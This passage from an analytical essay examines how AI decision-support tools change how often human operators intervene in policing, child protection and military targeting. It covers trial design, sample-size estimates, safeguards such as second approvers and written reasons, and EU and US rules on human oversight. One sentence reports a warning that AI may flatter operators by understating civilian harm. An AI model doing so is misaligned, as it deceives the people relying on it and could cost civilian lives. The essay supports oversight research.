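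Of the four designs, only test cases let an agency safely give operators wrong advice. They can also measure severity, if operators choose from responses that the researchers ranked beforehand. It makes sense to combine test cases with a trial of whole teams. If interventions rise by 30 percent in the trial but operators judge the test cases the same way with and without the tool, a larger caseload is the likely cause.

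### Exposure, workload and trust

Even a randomized trial can mismeasure a tool's effect if operators' response depends on how often they see the tool. As in the earlier example from Raji and Liu, a trial that shows scores to a judge in only half the cases can understate the effect of a full rollout.

Workload can instead make a trial overstate the tool's effect. Suppose that always following the software would change the detention rate by 20 points, and that 30 percent of the scores are high. Suppose also that judges become less responsive as they see more high scores, with a drop of 40 points for a judge who saw only high scores. A trial that provides scores in half the cases would then overstate the effect by 1.2 points (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 2). But Raji and Liu note that the evidence on overloaded people is mixed. Some researchers have found that people short of time rely on the software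 more, which would make the trial understate the effect.

Operators who keep seeing wrong alerts lose trust in them and stop responding. Raji and Liu cite a finding that even a few bad predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can cause alert fatigue among clinicians. An agency that pilots an early, error-prone version of a tool may therefore see little change in how operators intervene, then find that they follow the improved version much more closely.

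To deal with the exposure problem, Raji and Liu suggest randomizing by decision-maker, so that some see the tool's output in all their cases and others in none. When they reassigned Dane County's cases among simulated judges, the choice of design changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the model assumes, so this result shows only how large the error could be. Randomizing this way also requires many decision-makers, because with only two judges, the effect of the score can't be separated from any difference in how strict they are.

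### How many incidents a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If incidents are independent and both groups have equal exposure, the control group needs about

7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

incidents, where r is the rate with the tool divided by the rate without it. The table converts this into officer-years, using the 2.6 use-of-force incidents per 100 officers a month that Chicago's patrol officers had before they received Tasers.

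| Real rise in force | Incidents needed in the control group | Officer-years in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 5,300 |
| 20% | 430 | 1,400 |
| 48% | 86 | 270 |
| 100% | 25 | 80 |

The group with the tool must be as large as the group without it. At Chicago's rate, the 1,035 officers without cameras in the Washington trial would have needed about five years to provide enough incidents to detect a 10 percent rise. A small department could detect a rise of 48 percent, the figure for City of London officers with Tasers.

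Real trials need more incidents than this because incidents within a team are correlated. If each team contributes 20 incidents and the correlation is just 0.05, the number of incidents required nearly doubles.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do find. If the real rise is 10 percent and the control group has 86 incidents, only an observed rise of about a third or more would be statistically significant, and that is at least three times the real rise. A department that reads about a dramatic result from a small trial should expect a smaller effect.

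Researchers need far fewer people if they use test cases. To detect a rise in the action rate from 50 to 55 percent on doubtful cases, they need about 1,560 decisions with the tool and the same number without it, assuming the decisions are independent. If each analyst judges 40 cases, which could take an afternoon, that requires 78 analysts.

### Limiting the supply of cases

A cap on alerts limits caseload, but no trial appears to have compared operators with and without one. The best indirect evidence comes from Colorado's child protection teams, whose limited capacity may have kept the number of investigations from rising when they were given a risk score.

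In war, the equivalent would be a minimum review time for each target, which would cap how many targets a given staff can approve. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or 425 a day. If each target needed two staff-hours of review, about 106 people working eight-hour shifts could review a day's targets. The obstacle would probably be finding enough qualified people rather than the total hours, and planners could review much of the first day's list before a war began. A minimum time would be dangerous for a missile crew about to fire, so it would need an exception for urgent threats, and commanders might apply that exception too broadly.

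Raising an alert's cut-off also reduces caseload. Suppose a higher cut-off makes the gunshot detector in the earlier example flag 80 percent of gunshots instead of 90 percent, and 0.3 percent of other noises instead of 1 percent. The share of dispatches to harmless noises falls from 30 to 13 percent, but police miss another 50 shootings a month, some of which may have a wounded victim at the scene. Meta faced a similar trade-off when it raised its cut-offs in 2025.

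### Safeguards that change the threshold

Most other safeguards affect the action rate by changing what operators stand to lose. The table applies some of them to the operator from the earlier examples, with B = 10, H = 8 and c = 2. The added costs are invented.

| Safeguard | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Written reasons for acting (cost 1) | 0.61 |
| Written reasons for dismissing an alert (cost 1) | 0.50 |
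| Review of missed cases only (penalty 5) | 0.43 |
| Review of mistaken interventions only (penalty 5) | 0.65 |
| Review of both (penalty 5 each) | 0.54 |

The best evidence for requiring written reasons comes from New York, where stops fell and searches became more productive after the police department introduced a new documentation rule. An agency should be careful about which decision it asks operators to justify. Many systems ask for a reason only when the operator overrides the software, which makes acting the easier choice whenever the software recommends it. Requiring a reason for acting also has a drawback. The extra paperwork stops operators from acting on cases with a probability between 0.56 and 0.61, even though these are more likely real than not. That is an improvement only if operators had been underestimating the harm of their mistakes.

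A narrower rule would require written reasons for acting against a warning. Commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, according to recent reporting cited by Just Security. That conflicts with the earlier account that an analyst's note never reached them. If the newer account is right, a commander who had to explain in writing why the warnings didn't matter might have asked someone to check the intelligence.

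Reviewing both missed cases and mistaken interventions barely moves operators' threshold for intervening, but it gives them a reason to take more care over every case. Missed cases are hard to find because nobody may ever report the armed man whom an officer let walk past, whereas a wrongful arrest tends to produce a complaint. Reviewers would need to examine a random sample of cases where the operator did nothing.

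Operators who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice have to think about the evidence without its influence. Raji and Liu cite *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that features that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. Participants in the drone experiments also answered first, but they still usually gave in when the robot disagreed, unlike the West Point cadets, who could often check a guide. Recording a judgment first probably protects operators only if they can check it.

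It is also hard to apply to software that finds targets, because the analyst sees a building only after the software has proposed it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that such systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in identifying and selecting targets. A partial solution would be to mix proposed sites with ordinary buildings in training exercises, without telling analysts which are which, and count how many ordinary buildings they approve.

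**A second approver.** Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, approves 20 percent of mistaken targets. If two reviewers must agree, they approve only 4 percent. If the second reviewer knows that the first said yes, and so approves 60 percent of the mistaken targets the first approved, the figure is 12 percent. In this example, half of the reduction depends on hiding the first answer from the second reviewer.

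Requiring approval from two independent reviewers would also raise the share of real cases turned down from 10 percent to 19 percent. That may be acceptable for account suspensions, but in child protection it could leave more injured children without a visit. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review only when an AI system's output is uncertain or anomalous. Fewer real cases would then be turned down, as long as the system's uncertainty is measured accurately. A second approval also doesn't restrain operators who can bypass it, as the principal at Kenwood High School could.

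### Training on harms and liability

Training changes how often operators intervene by changing the consequences they expect from a mistake. It also changes how hard they intervene if they choose milder options. The strongest evidence is the trial of a national police safety course, which made officers less likely to use force. Chicago's Taser retraining is weaker evidence because it had no untrained comparison group.

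Teaching operators to fear liability can go too far, which may be why fatal police shootings rose after courts restricted Tasers.

Because people who know a little about AI tools may rely on them too much, CSET recommends thorough training, exams for operators involved in lethal operations, and regular recertification of units. An exam could include wrong recommendations both to strike and to hold fire, and fail candidates who accept too many of either. If it tested only for wrongful strikes, a candidate could pass by never approving a strike.

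### A fixed limit on civilian harm

Shany and Shereshevsky propose presuming AI-assisted strikes illegal above a fixed limit on civilian harm. This would affect the action rate by ruling out some strikes. It would also affect severity, because planners may choose a smaller bomb or attack at night to stay under the limit. No army appears to have tested such a rule in a way that would show its effect.

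A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike doesn't cap the total for a campaign. With a limit of 5, 20 strikes could kill 100 civilians and 200 strikes could kill 1,000. Since the proposal responds to software that increases the number of targets, a limit on the campaign's total seems a better fit. But commanders who used up the total early might have to hold off striking a rocket launcher that was killing civilians on their own side. Making the limit a presumption that commanders can rebut with strong evidence would avoid the worst of these cases.

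The limit would also depend on honest estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that AI may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An auditor could look for an unusual number of estimates just below the limit. Planners might have understated the harm or made the strikes safer, and counts of the dead after the strikes would help show which.

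Some officers and analysts object to such restrictions more generally. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula argues that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against a power like China, where the pace and scale would be very different. That is a reason to set different limits for different wars, but reviewers in a faster war would also have less time to notice civilian sites such as schools.

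### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies from this requirement as disproportionate.

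These rules don't apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the human-oversight duties are unchanged.

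Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers over-reliance on a system but not under-reliance, and it doesn't require anyone to measure whether operators intervene more often once they have the system. An agency could comply fully without ever learning that its interventions had doubled. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The US Department of Defense's main policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by making clear which actions they must perform and which the system will. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems. According to CNN, other American law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in targeting.

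Policymakers have paid less attention to AI-enabled decision support systems than to autonomous weapons because a person still makes the decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that this person can become a passive approver, and that the two types of system can be hard to tell apart in practice.

Congress may close part of the gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version of the defense bill would extend the directive to AI used for planning, target development and strike recommendations. The Senate's version would require realistic testing and train personnel to question, override or disengage military AI. In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but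 worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

Just Security finds that the proposals leave out how much time a reviewer needs, how fast an AI-assisted campaign can go, and any systematic assessment of civilian harm from AI. Several rely on accuracy tests. Under Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon could waive a ban on some autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. A weapon could meet that standard and still lead an army to strike three times as often. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton comes closest to measuring such a shift, because it would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its operators' performance.

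Pentagon policy may be moving toward less human involvement. A January 2026 memo apparently dropped a requirement about operators' judgment over autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April to include systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

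In that arrangement a strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, so whoever stops it now bears the effort and personal risk, c. The threshold for letting the strike proceed becomes (H − c) / (B + H). With the same operator and the same evidence, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.33.
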